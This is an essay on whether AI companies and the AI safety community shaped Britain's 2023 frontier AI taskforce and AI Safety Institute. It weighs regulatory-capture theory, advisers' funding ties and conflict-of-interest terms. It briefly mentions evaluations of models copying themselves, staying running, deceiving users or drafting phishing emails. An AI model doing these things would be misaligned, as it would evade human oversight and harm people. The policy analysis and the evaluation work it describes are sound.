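# The influence of AI companies and the AI safety community on Britain's policy of testing AI models

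## The taskforce, the summit and the meaning of regulatory capture

Since 2023 the British government has employed its own researchers to test the most capable general-purpose AI models, with the consent of the companies that build them. The best known of these companies, which are called frontier labs, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several people who advised ministers on the project, or later ran it, came from the labs or from a circle of researchers and donors who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Critics concluded that the industry had designed its own oversight, while defenders replied that hardly anyone else understood the technology. Judging between them requires some history, an understanding of what model tests can do, and a stricter definition of "regulatory capture" than the everyday one.

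### From taskforce to institute

Before the taskforce had any money, ministers had ruled out new AI legislation for the time being. Their white paper of March 2023 left existing regulators to oversee the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In it, they judged that specific action on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, would be "premature" (quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025).

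On 24 April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. They modelled it on the team that had procured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, and it reported directly to them. Its purpose at that point was largely industrial. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the money would go on infrastructure and public service procurement, to give Britain "sovereign" capability and encourage businesses to adopt the technology. Donelan promised to put safety and reliability first, on the grounds that people would not adopt systems they did not trust.

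Eight weeks later, the emphasis had moved to safety research. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, dated 18 June, said that the new chair would lead this research in the run-up to an international summit that autumn, and that AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth recalled in the AI Safety Institute's fourth progress report (2024) that the technology department had only one AI researcher when he arrived. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September.

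Sunak announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. It launched on 2 November, the last day of the Bletchley Park summit, whose agenda and guest list also drew complaints. Under its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing, while the department kept the search for public-sector uses of AI and the building of national capability. After the initial £100 million, the institute was to receive the taskforce's 2024–25 budget each year until the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. It had two dozen researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 technical staff by May. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and now reports funding of £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff.

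The taskforce's focus moved from adoption to safety between April and June, and the cause of that shift matters to any claim of regulatory capture. It is less clear whether the shift itself supports such a claim, because a taskforce that spent its money on bringing foundation models into hospitals and schools might have suited the companies selling them at least as well as one that tested them.

### What an evaluation can do

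An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In an early account of its approach, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described four kinds. The simplest is a fixed set of questions put to many models. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, specialists spend time trying to break a model's safeguards. In one early exercise, basic prompting was enough to do this. Human uplift studies test whether a person with a model gets further in a harmful task than a person with a search engine. In agent evaluations, testers give a model tools and a goal and see how far it gets. One agent, told to steal a student's login details, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from.

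Testing a model produces information, but what happens next depends on the law. Under a licensing regime, a company may not release its model until an authority agrees, and a prohibition takes the decision away from the company altogether. The AI Safety Institute has neither power. It can examine a model with the company's permission and report what it finds, but it cannot block the release. By the UK government's definition, the institute's evaluations are not pass/fail tests and set no conditions for deployment. The institute declined to call any system "safe", left release decisions to the companies and described its work as a "secondary check". Donelan (2023) wrote in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine government regulation.

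Much of the British quarrel arises because people with opposite plans can both support testing. A licensing authority would need good tests before it could refuse anyone a licence, so a person who wants binding law has good reason to build a testing institute first. A lab that fears licensing also has reason to welcome the institute, if it expects tests to replace law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all praised the new institute in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, but their praise is compatible with either plan.

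### The labs and the safety community

The safety community consists of the researchers, charities and funders whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction. Many of them started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A good part of the community's money and staff comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. However, many effective altruists work on other problems, such as malaria or farm animal welfare, and the movement has no appeal for many of the people who worry about AI.

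This community has long had financial and personal ties to the labs. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, then the largest grant-maker in effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. It disclosed at the time that its director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, one of them Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI to found Anthropic with several colleagues. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

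The two groups differed over that charity's best-known act, a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Hogarth signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. On 30 May all three did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the letter, the statement proposed no specific action. A lab that paused would lose revenue and perhaps its lead over rivals, while a charity would lose nothing.

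The safety community and the labs cannot be neatly separated by organisation, since many safety researchers work inside labs, some because they believe careful people should be at the forefront of AI development. Ritchie and colleagues are also involved in the dispute they describe. They wrote their history at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in the safety community, and Anderljung had argued in 2023 for regulating frontier models. In the British cases, evidence that the safety community had influence does not by itself show that the labs did. An adviser who hoped for a pause got voluntary testing instead, and on that point the labs got what they wanted.

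### Theories of capture

The modern argument dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler proposed in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. He argued that an industry with political influence will want to use the state's power to coerce to secure subsidies, curbs on substitute products, price-fixing and, above all, barriers to new rivals. For example, the American airline regulator had not admitted one new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Stigler also found that American states in the early 1930s set tighter weight limits for lorries where railway hauls were short, which is where lorries took most business from the railways. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although the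 idea is now known by his name.

Applied to AI, Stigler's theory predicts that the labs would seek licences too costly for small competitors. Britain has no such licence. Critics there mostly complain instead that the labs helped to prevent binding rules. Later scholars have extended the concept of regulatory capture to include industries that weaken or prevent regulation.

As scholars applied the concept of capture more widely, they often relied on weaker evidence. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) criticise Stigler for teaching a generation to infer a rule's purpose from its effects. By that method any policy could count as capture, because every policy benefits somebody. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a client not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission, because it would come round to the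 railways' view in time. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one man with a stake in the matter expected it.

Carpenter and Moss therefore define capture narrowly. Regulation must turn consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry, and the industry must have brought this about by its own intent and action. Whoever alleges capture owes three things:

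- an account of the public interest that an opponent could show to be wrong
- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

They admit that requiring evidence of intent will miss some real cases, but accept this because they think false alarms are far more common. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or with a complete replacement, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. The remedy for weak capture is to repair the existing regulation. In a footnote they allow that interests other than industry can also capture policy, and mention activists who value safety more highly than the public does. This matters for Britain because some critics say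 the same of the safety community.

The kind of capture that is hardest to identify needs neither bribes nor threats. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter of the same volume, asks why American bank regulators so often sided with banks in the years before the crash of 2007–2009. Kwak argues that this was partly because officials tend to favour people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. The chapter cites a laboratory experiment in which players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers of money from the others, although the organisers had assigned the labels in effect at random. It also describes a bank executive in 2010 who mistook an official for one of the newly arrived consumer-protection staff. "No, I'm one of you," the official said, and named the older bank regulator.

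Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that such influences determined a policy, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. Cultural capture also doesn't always meet the strict definition of capture, since the position an official absorbs may be a reasonable reading of the public interest. Identity can also work against industry influence. Kwak observes that people who seek work at an environmental agency probably hold strong views about protecting the environment. A researcher who leaves a lab because its products frighten her may have more in common with them than with the bank regulator.

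Research on capture in AI policy is young. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most methodical study. It draws on 17 online interviews with policy experts, held in January and February of that year. The team did not invite anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. It showed each expert a table of ways in which companies can influence policy, asked which currently mattered most, and coded the transcripts. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and remedies officials consider at all, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and the withholding or selective release of information in nine. Influence through the media and deference to the industry's status each came up in seven.

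The examples of agenda-setting are directly relevant to Britain. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is the lab's written promise to add safeguards or stop when evaluations reveal a set level of danger. Some experts worried that it would become the template for regulation. The one British interviewee said companies ran workshops for policymakers that framed which harms were important, and feared that a political question in which many groups had a stake was being reduced to a technical discipline.

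These numbers record what experts thought important after seeing a list, not how much influence anyone had. The study is also mainly about the United States, where most of the interviewees did not think policy was captured, though many disliked the amount of industry influence. Only three raised the risk of rules that shut out competitors, while more feared weak regulation or none. Wei and colleagues define capture more loosely than Carpenter and Moss, as a result against the public interest that comes from industry influence, with no separate test of intent. Birhane, Angius and colleagues go further in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* and identify 249 instances of capture mechanisms, which include framing public debate and evading existing law. A count like this can show that companies are active, but not that a given government would otherwise have chosen differently.

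### Three questions for the British cases

The standard set by Carpenter and Moss turns into three questions that one can put to each episode in the British story.

Judging whether policy moved from the public interest towards what the labs wanted requires a standard for the public interest. People disagree about what that should be, and the experts in the American interviews named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Sunak offered a usable standard shortly before the summit, when he said that the labs should not be left "marking their own homework". On that view, the public interest lies in an outside check that the companies cannot stop. This standard is definite enough to argue with, though someone who thinks the danger is slight, or who cares more about discrimination or monopoly, may reject it.

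A meeting, a draft, a donation or a condition attached to model access would count as evidence that the labs or their allies acted to bring about the change, and would help show how. A shared outlook is weaker evidence, for the reasons Kwak gives. Whether the safety community counts as an ally has to be decided issue by issue, because it sided with the labs on some matters and against them on others.

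Ministers had declined to legislate before Hogarth or his researchers arrived, so that first decision would have been the same without them, though they may have helped to keep it in place.

A regulator's earlier career in industry does not by itself establish whether regulatory capture has occurred. In a hypothetical case, a chemist spends ten years at a water company, then joins the drinking-water inspectorate and recommends weekly sampling for a certain contaminant. Her old employer had asked for weekly sampling, while campaigners had wanted continuous monitoring. Her recommendation could reflect capture, but it could equally reflect her experience of running continuous monitors and her knowledge that they raise false alarms every time it rains.

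Suppose the inspectorate's first draft required the monitors, the company wrote to her asking for their removal, and she struck them out without looking at the trial data, although her superiors had been ready to approve them. That would be a strong case for capture. If the inspectorate had instead settled on weekly sampling a year before it hired her, there would be no case against her, whatever her old colleagues hoped. Her replacement might be a career civil servant who never worked for a water company but is rather in awe of people who have, and he could remove the same requirement.

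## The advisers and researchers of the 2023 taskforce

The taskforce published its first list of advisers, researchers and partner organisations on 7 September 2023, 11 weeks after Hogarth took charge. Critics soon read the list as proof that people with an unusual fear of AI, or a stake in it, had taken over British policy.

### The names on the list

The advisory board had seven members, three of whom worked in national security. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) explained in its first progress report that some risks from frontier models touched on that field. Anne Keast-Butler ran GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Matt Collins was a deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren, a former venture capitalist, was chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, was there to speak about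 the use of AI in front-line services. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, had co-founded a firm that invests in technology start-ups and was also one of the prime minister's representatives for the summit.

The other two were AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on deep learning. In 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction. Paul Christiano had run the team at OpenAI that tried to make language models act as people intend, and later co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a charity. He was the only board member who had worked at a frontier lab.

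The progress report listed no decisions for the board to make, but it described more specific jobs for the researchers. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford. David Krueger, who led a research group at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before the summit. Nitarshan Rajkumar had interrupted a PhD to join the department in April, and was the only AI researcher Hogarth found there. The report did not name their colleagues, who had experience from DeepMind, Microsoft and three safety research groups.

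Six organisations became partners. ARC Evals, the testing arm of Christiano's charity, had tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and keep themselves running before the companies released them. It was to study risks just beyond what current models could do, with help from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, and RAND, an American policy research institute. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, worked on hacking risks. Heidy Khlaaf, who led its work on the project, had evaluated the safety of the programming model Codex while at OpenAI. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways of governing technology, lent its two founders to write tests of models' effects on society. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, was to connect the taskforce with other scientists.

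| | Advisory board | Researchers | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety community | Bengio, Christiano | Krueger | ARC Evals, Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety |
| National security | Collins, Keast-Butler, van Someren | | |
| Elsewhere | Clifford, Stokes-Lampard | Gal, Rajkumar | RAND, Trail of Bits, Collective Intelligence Project |

On this count, six of the 16 people came from the safety community and three from national security. Bengio is a borderline case, because he had made his career as an academic and had only recently begun to warn of human extinction. None of the 16 worked for a frontier lab at the time, though Christiano and Khlaaf had previously worked for OpenAI.

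On 30 October, before the summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced in its second progress report that Jade Leung had joined from OpenAI, where she had led work on how governments and companies should govern very advanced AI, including frontier regulation. Rumman Chowdhury, who had run Twitter's machine learning ethics team, joined at the same time to work on social harms. The taskforce also expanded to 11 partners, including two new ones: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their users, and Faculty, a British AI company.

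### The end of the AI Council

When ministers set up the taskforce, they already had a committee of independent advisers on AI, the AI Council. It dated from 2019 and advised them on topics including skills, data ethics, defence and regulation. It met for the last time on 21 June 2023, three days after the government announced Hogarth's appointment.

On 13 June, Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, had recommended dissolving the council while "prioritising meaningful input from leading global tech companies". In *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), they complained that the government's advisers had overlooked large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. They thought most of the real expertise was inside the companies. They also wanted industry experts to spend a year at a time working for the taskforce, under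 a code of conduct that would limit regulatory capture without being onerous.

This paper is useful to anyone who suspects that the industry captured policy, since Blair and Hague openly proposed taking less advice from an independent committee and more from the industry. The labs would have liked other parts of it less. Blair and Hague warned that competition kept companies from putting safety first, and they proposed a national laboratory to test advanced models, whose tests might be made compulsory.

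It is also unclear whether Blair and Hague's advice brought the council to an end. The council held its last meeting only eight days after their paper was published. In *AI Council* (2023), the UK government said the council ended because members' terms of up to three years were running out and the March white paper had already promised a review of its role. The government may already have been willing to close the council when Blair and Hague gave their advice.

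The old council's membership also complicates any account in which independent experts made way for industry. The UK government listed 19 members, who sat as individuals. They included Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind, Marc Warner of Faculty, people from BT and Mastercard, and several professors. Unlike the old council, the new board had no serving executive from the labs.

The more serious loss was breadth. The council had included members from an NHS training academy and a charitable foundation, while the new board had one doctor to represent the people on whom the technology would be used. Ministers promised a wider group of advisers and invited all the council's members to join it. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the minister Paul Scully was still describing this group in the future tense on 26 October, four months after the council's last meeting.

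That September, ministers closed a second panel, which had advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body concerned with matters such as the public sector's use of algorithms. The Record reported that they disbanded it without a public announcement. According to Computer Weekly, the panel's interim chair, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, said that nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand. By the time of the summit, the taskforce's board was in place, and ministers had closed two panels with wider remits.

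### What the critics alleged

The best-known attack appeared in Politico on 14 September, a week after the progress report. The central charge of Laurie Clarke's article, "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans", was that people from the American technology industry who expected catastrophe were steering the prime minister. Later critics built on it. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* cites the article in arguing that existential fears often overshadowed the harm that companies were already doing and drew officials away from enforcing existing law.

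The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, made a more detailed case, examining Clifford, Bengio, Krueger and Christiano. Byline Times published a shorter version as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. Clifford's alleged conflict of interest was commercial, since the founders of DeepMind had reportedly invested in his firm. The allegations about the other three concerned research funding, past jobs and membership of effective altruism. The underlying theory was that large technology companies gain from talk of doom because it distracts from their present failings and helps them to "pull up the drawbridge" against newcomers.

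Britain has not created the barrier to new rivals that Stigler's theory predicts. Distraction is more plausible in the British case, because it could work without any rule and even if every researcher involved was sincere.

The department did not respond to Byline Times's request for comment, and neither version contains a reply from any of the four. The official case for the appointments therefore comes from other sources. The Frontier AI Taskforce had argued, as Sunak later did, that the companies should not be left to test themselves. In Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*, Hogarth described the board as a mixture of academia, industry and government, and said the taskforce would strengthen Britain's AI sector as well as make models safer.

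### Checking the grants and friendships

The claims about Christiano's past are largely correct. At the time of the $30 million grant, he and Dario Amodei were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky, and Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that both were also its technical advisers. As part of the deal, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its work on safety and governance.

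These ties were close, but the money went from the safety community to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy wrote that the main benefit it expected from the grant was a role in shaping OpenAI's approach to safety, and that it had disagreed with the lab's early enthusiasm for distributing AI as widely as possible. The grant is good evidence that a funder in the safety community wanted influence over OpenAI in 2017, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI wanted from the British government six years later.

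Christiano left OpenAI in 2021. Byline Times asked the department whether he still had a financial interest in the company, but got no answer. If he did still have one, he stood to gain from the success of a company whose models the taskforce was going to test, which would matter far more than his old living arrangements.

Other claims about Christiano remain allegations. The Citizens reported that effective altruist funders had given ARC extensive support and that Karnofsky advised it. Byline Times added that Ought, a non-profit with Christiano on its board, took $5 million from a fund belonging to FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange. Even if true, this has no obvious bearing on the labs.

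The case against Krueger illustrates why it matters who receives a grant. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. The Citizens itemised the sum as five grants:

- $1 million from Open Philanthropy
- $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- $250,000 from Open Philanthropy
- $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund
- $10,000 from the EA Foundation Fund

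The funders' pages confirm two of the five grants but show that neither went to Krueger "personally". Open Philanthropy gave the $250,000 for the University of Cambridge, over four years, to support his research on machine learning. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists up to $200,000 for PhD students and computing in his laboratory. Together the two grants make up about a fifth of the alleged total. The other $1.89 million may also have been research money, but that is unconfirmed. The Citizens missed at least one related grant, of $140,050, from Open Philanthropy to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for its collaboration with him.

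A research grant still gives a young professor a reason to please his funders if he relies on one group of them for his students' wages, even if none of the money goes to him. But these funders were charities worried about catastrophe, and relying on them is not the same as relying on OpenAI or Google.

Bengio's alleged ties were to industry. The Citizens reported that Google had supported Mila, the institute he founded, with $10 million in three instalments from 2016. If the figure is right, the money went to a large research centre, which Blair and Hague cited as an example of what publicly funded laboratories can achieve. The Citizens also reported that ServiceNow, a business software company, agreed to pay $10 million to key staff of Bengio's start-up, including him, when it bought the firm in 2020. That would be personal income, but ServiceNow is not a frontier lab. Bengio also signed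 the pause letter, which fits poorly with the idea that he served Google's interests.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND, one of the taskforce's partners, $5 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, who divided the money among several projects. Whether this funding affected RAND researchers' work for the taskforce is unknown.

One complaint, about transparency over conflicts of interest, is still justified. The progress report said that appointments would follow the department's normal policy on such conflicts, but the department would not tell Byline Times what that meant in practice. Hogarth's arrangements were somewhat clearer, since the UK government announced on his appointment that he had agreed to sell certain holdings. The public had no comparable account of the seven advisers' arrangements.

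### From association to influence

The turn towards safety came between April and June, but the board did not exist until September. Bengio, Christiano and Krueger therefore took up their official roles too late to cause that turn, though any of them could have spoken to ministers earlier.

Rajkumar is the exception. Donelan recruited him herself, and nothing suggests that a lab was involved. He did have a professional link with Krueger, since *David Krueger*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists a paper that they wrote with 20 others. Rajkumar arrived in April, just as the taskforce was starting. The AI Safety Institute later described him as Donelan's AI policy adviser, and Hogarth's first progress report credited him with having "materially influenced" much of the government's investment in frontier AI safety. This is the plainest official statement of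 one person's influence in the episode, but The Citizens did not mention Rajkumar, who was a PhD student.

Advisers with no particular attachment to the safety community also wanted the state to test models, and they said so before Hogarth had hired anyone. A group within the old AI Council, led by Lawrence, wrote its briefing *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023) in April, following up a memo to ministers from December 2022. The briefing asked for a new national capability with seven functions, the first of which was a "proving ground" for rigorous testing of foundation models before deployment.

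Warner, the head of Faculty, helped with that briefing, and by October Faculty was a partner of the taskforce. He had recommended new public work as a committee member, and his company later helped carry it out, which is a more conventional conflict of interest than most of those the critics listed. This was not necessarily improper, since four other people worked on the briefing, and Blair and Hague reached a similar idea separately.

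The briefing's examples of harm included bias, false information, loss of privacy, monopoly and unemployment. It did not mention extinction or machines escaping human control. The newcomers of 2023 probably changed what the government tested models for, but they did not have to persuade it to test them.

The taskforce's demonstrations for the summit support this reading. They covered four subjects: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Loss of control is the characteristic fear of the safety community. Apollo Research was advising the taskforce on it, ARC Evals had developed tests of whether a model could survive on its own, and Krueger was helping to plan the research. One can therefore connect particular people with the choice of this subject, although the published reports do not record who proposed what.

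Some in the safety community thought they had won rather little. *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, a post written that autumn by someone preparing recommendations for the research group Convergence Analysis, called it a shame that neither the taskforce nor the summit addressed existential risk. The complaint was somewhat premature, because the summit programme, published soon afterwards, included a session on loss of control.

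The way Hogarth measured expertise also biased hiring towards people from the labs and the safety research groups. He judged the team by its members' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from three in June to 50 in September and 150 by the end of October. Few people elsewhere had that experience, so a taskforce trying to raise the total would have recruited from both, whether or not anyone lobbied it to. This is weak evidence of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because the hiring pattern could have arisen without any action by the industry. Kwak's idea of cultural capture fits better.

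In the second progress report, Hogarth thanked researchers he had met around San Francisco, who had been telling colleagues to join the taskforce and had used "their goodwill with company leaders" to promote its work. They were pressing the companies to take the government seriously, which is nearly the opposite of lobbying the government on a lab's behalf. But the taskforce was also relying on private favours inside the companies whose models it hoped to examine.

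Two of the people announced in 2023 had left by February 2024. The AI Safety Institute reported that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy after six months, and that Chowdhury would collaborate in some other way, partly so she could continue her other projects. Leung had become chief technology officer by May. A critic could see a pattern in the departure of Chowdhury, the specialist in social harms, and the promotion of Leung, the recruit from OpenAI, although Krueger, who left in the same period, had been the most outspoken of the institute's staff about extinction.

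Krueger's later career best illustrates how far the safety community's aims can be from those of the labs. He had written in the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* that he entered the field because of existential risk, and that technical research was unlikely to be decisive. After leaving the AI Safety Institute, he called many of the methods for managing that risk "silly" and "BS", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. He now wants enforceable international limits on what AI systems can do, and has suggested halting production of the most advanced chips. In *AI is not inevitable* he introduced Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns against the companies' race to build machines cleverer than people. Manifund's *Evitable* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund among the donors the non-profit expected. Earlier grants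 from these and other bodies had made Krueger look to The Citizens like an ally of big technology companies.

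## Financial interests and later jobs: Hogarth, Clifford and Sunak

Charities funded Krueger's research. Hogarth and Clifford, the taskforce's chair and vice-chair, had personally invested in technology companies, and Hogarth owned shares in Anthropic, whose models his team hoped to examine. Clifford and Sunak later went to work for Anthropic. Officials applied conflict-of-interest rules to all three men. The rules could prevent someone from profiting from a particular shareholding, but they did much less to address conflicts arising from advice that affected the whole AI sector or from the hope of a future job.

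### The shares Hogarth gave up

A government code requires board members of public bodies to declare any private interest, their own or a close relative's, that might conflict or appear to conflict with their duties. Hogarth declared his interests to the technology department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, and they agreed on safeguards that took effect on 14 June 2023, four days before the government announced his appointment.

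According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), four of Hogarth's investments fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, the safety start-up Conjecture, the AI security company Lakera and Stability AI, which makes image generators. He sold the first three. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged not to profit personally from them, though the department did not explain how.

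Hogarth also sold his stake in Faculty, although officials had judged it outside the taskforce's scope. That judgement looks odd in hindsight, because Faculty was a taskforce partner by October 2023. The department gave no dates for the sales, so it is unclear whether he still owned the Faculty shares then.

The most unusual safeguard was that Hogarth received what his shares had been worth in June 2023, when he became chair, whatever their value on the day of the sale. For example, if a hypothetical chair took office with £100,000 of shares in a lab, and his team's praise for the lab's safeguards attracted investors and raised the shares' value to £400,000, he would still get £100,000 when he sold them. Because he would know this from the start, he would never have a financial reason to praise the lab.

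| Invented holding | Worth in June 2023 | Worth when sold | The chair receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in a lab, which rise | £100,000 | £400,000 | £100,000 |
| Shares in a lab, which fall | £100,000 | £40,000 | £100,000, if anyone will pay it |
| Passive stake in a fund that owns shares in the lab | £100,000 | £400,000 | £400,000 |

If the price rises, the buyer gets £300,000 of value without paying for it, so it matters who the buyer is. The department did not name Hogarth's buyer. If the price falls, a chair who has not yet found a buyer still has some reason to hope the lab does not collapse. The rule does not cover gains from before June 2023, which is reasonable because Hogarth made them as a private investor.

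The fund in the last row matters because Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, and continued his normal duties there. He promised to stay out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. However, the agreement exempted interests in which he counted as a minority passive investor in a collective fund. The department did not disclose whether he had any such AI holdings, or how large they were.

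He also agreed to take no part in procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass non-public information to outside interests. The second promise is hard to keep in full, even for an honest person. Someone who has seen confidential tests of the newest models knows roughly how fast they are improving, and can't forget it when Plural considers investing in a start-up that AI might soon make obsolete.

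The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) first published this register on 18 October 2024, 16 months after the safeguards began. Until then, the public knew that Hogarth had agreed to sell some investments, but not the terms. By the time the register was published, the taskforce had negotiated access to models, the summit had taken place, and the institute had begun testing. Publication has also lagged since. The department's February 2025 update shows his term ending on 9 December 2025, yet the AI Security Institute still listed him as chair in June 2026.

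The secrecy was a fault, but the safeguards were fairly strict. Anthropic has grown enormously since June 2023, so Hogarth probably lost a good deal of money by taking the chair. If he favoured the labs, those shares are unlikely to be the reason.

### Clifford's terms and the limits of recusal

Clifford's interests were more spread out. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) shows that, besides his posts at the taskforce and the summit that September, he chaired ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which spends public money on high-risk science, and was a director of Entrepreneur First, his start-up investment firm.

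Clifford's private holdings became public later. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists 40 direct investments, including Entrepreneur First and Faculty, though he had sold his Faculty stake by then. It also lists four investments through a partnership and six private funds. One direct investment was in Phasecraft, a quantum software company that Hogarth chaired, and one fund was Plural Platform, which appears to belong to Hogarth's firm. Most of the declared ties are to start-ups, but Clifford also had one to the safety community through a family member, who was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI and had spent some time on secondment to the department.

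None of Clifford's listed holdings was in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Critics emphasised instead that DeepMind's founders had reportedly invested in his firm, Entrepreneur First. This cannot be checked against the department's list, which covers Clifford's own holdings but not his firm's investors. If the report is right, he had a reason to stay on good terms with people who might invest again, but no share in DeepMind's profits. That fits Kwak's account of social ties and status better than it fits a financial conflict of interest.

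The register sets out detailed safeguards for only one of Clifford's posts, as the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities from January 2025. There is nothing comparable for his work on the summit or the taskforce's board. As adviser he accepted these terms, among others, for companies with a significant business in AI, computing infrastructure or digital skills:

- He would make no new investments in them, and would not change the size of his existing shareholdings without written permission.
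- He would take no part in decisions to buy or sell stakes in them.
- He would try to sell his Faculty shares, for no more than they were worth when he signed.
- Entrepreneur First would not invest in any of them that he had advised or coached since his appointment.

He also had to stay out of all public procurement decisions. During the appointment and for ten weeks afterwards, he could not make investment decisions or give Entrepreneur First investment advice. The permanent secretary could lift the investment restrictions early, after confirming that he had no commercially valuable confidential information.

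This was a freeze, whereas Hogarth had mostly had to sell. A freeze stops an adviser from trading on what he learns in government, but he can still profit from his own recommendations. For example, if an adviser has £50,000 in a company that rents out computing power and persuades ministers to spend heavily on computing, his stake may double without his buying or selling anything. Under Hogarth's terms, he would have sold the stake for £50,000 and missed the later gain.

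Recusal, which means withdrawing from a decision in which one has an interest, also works better for narrow decisions, such as a choice between two suppliers, than for broad ones. An adviser can't recuse himself from AI policy as a whole, because ministers appointed him to advise on it.

The terms also recorded that the department did not expect Clifford's roles at the institute and ARIA to conflict with his new one. That may have been right about his finances, but he was now advising the prime minister on how to spread the use of AI while sitting on the board of a body that looked for the dangers of AI. Even if he did both jobs in good faith, one could have influenced how he did the other.

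### Sunak's posts at Microsoft and Anthropic

Sunak left office in July 2024 and became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. Former ministers had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) about such jobs. The committee considered whether each job might be a reward for something Sunak had done in office, and whether the company might gain unfairly from his knowledge or contacts.

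In its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak's post at Anthropic, ACOBA did not regard the job as a reward for his decisions in office. Apart from any contact at large events, Sunak had met the company once, at a round table with the heads of the labs in May 2023. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic, and Sunak told the committee that the company had approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition. He said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had set up with his wife.

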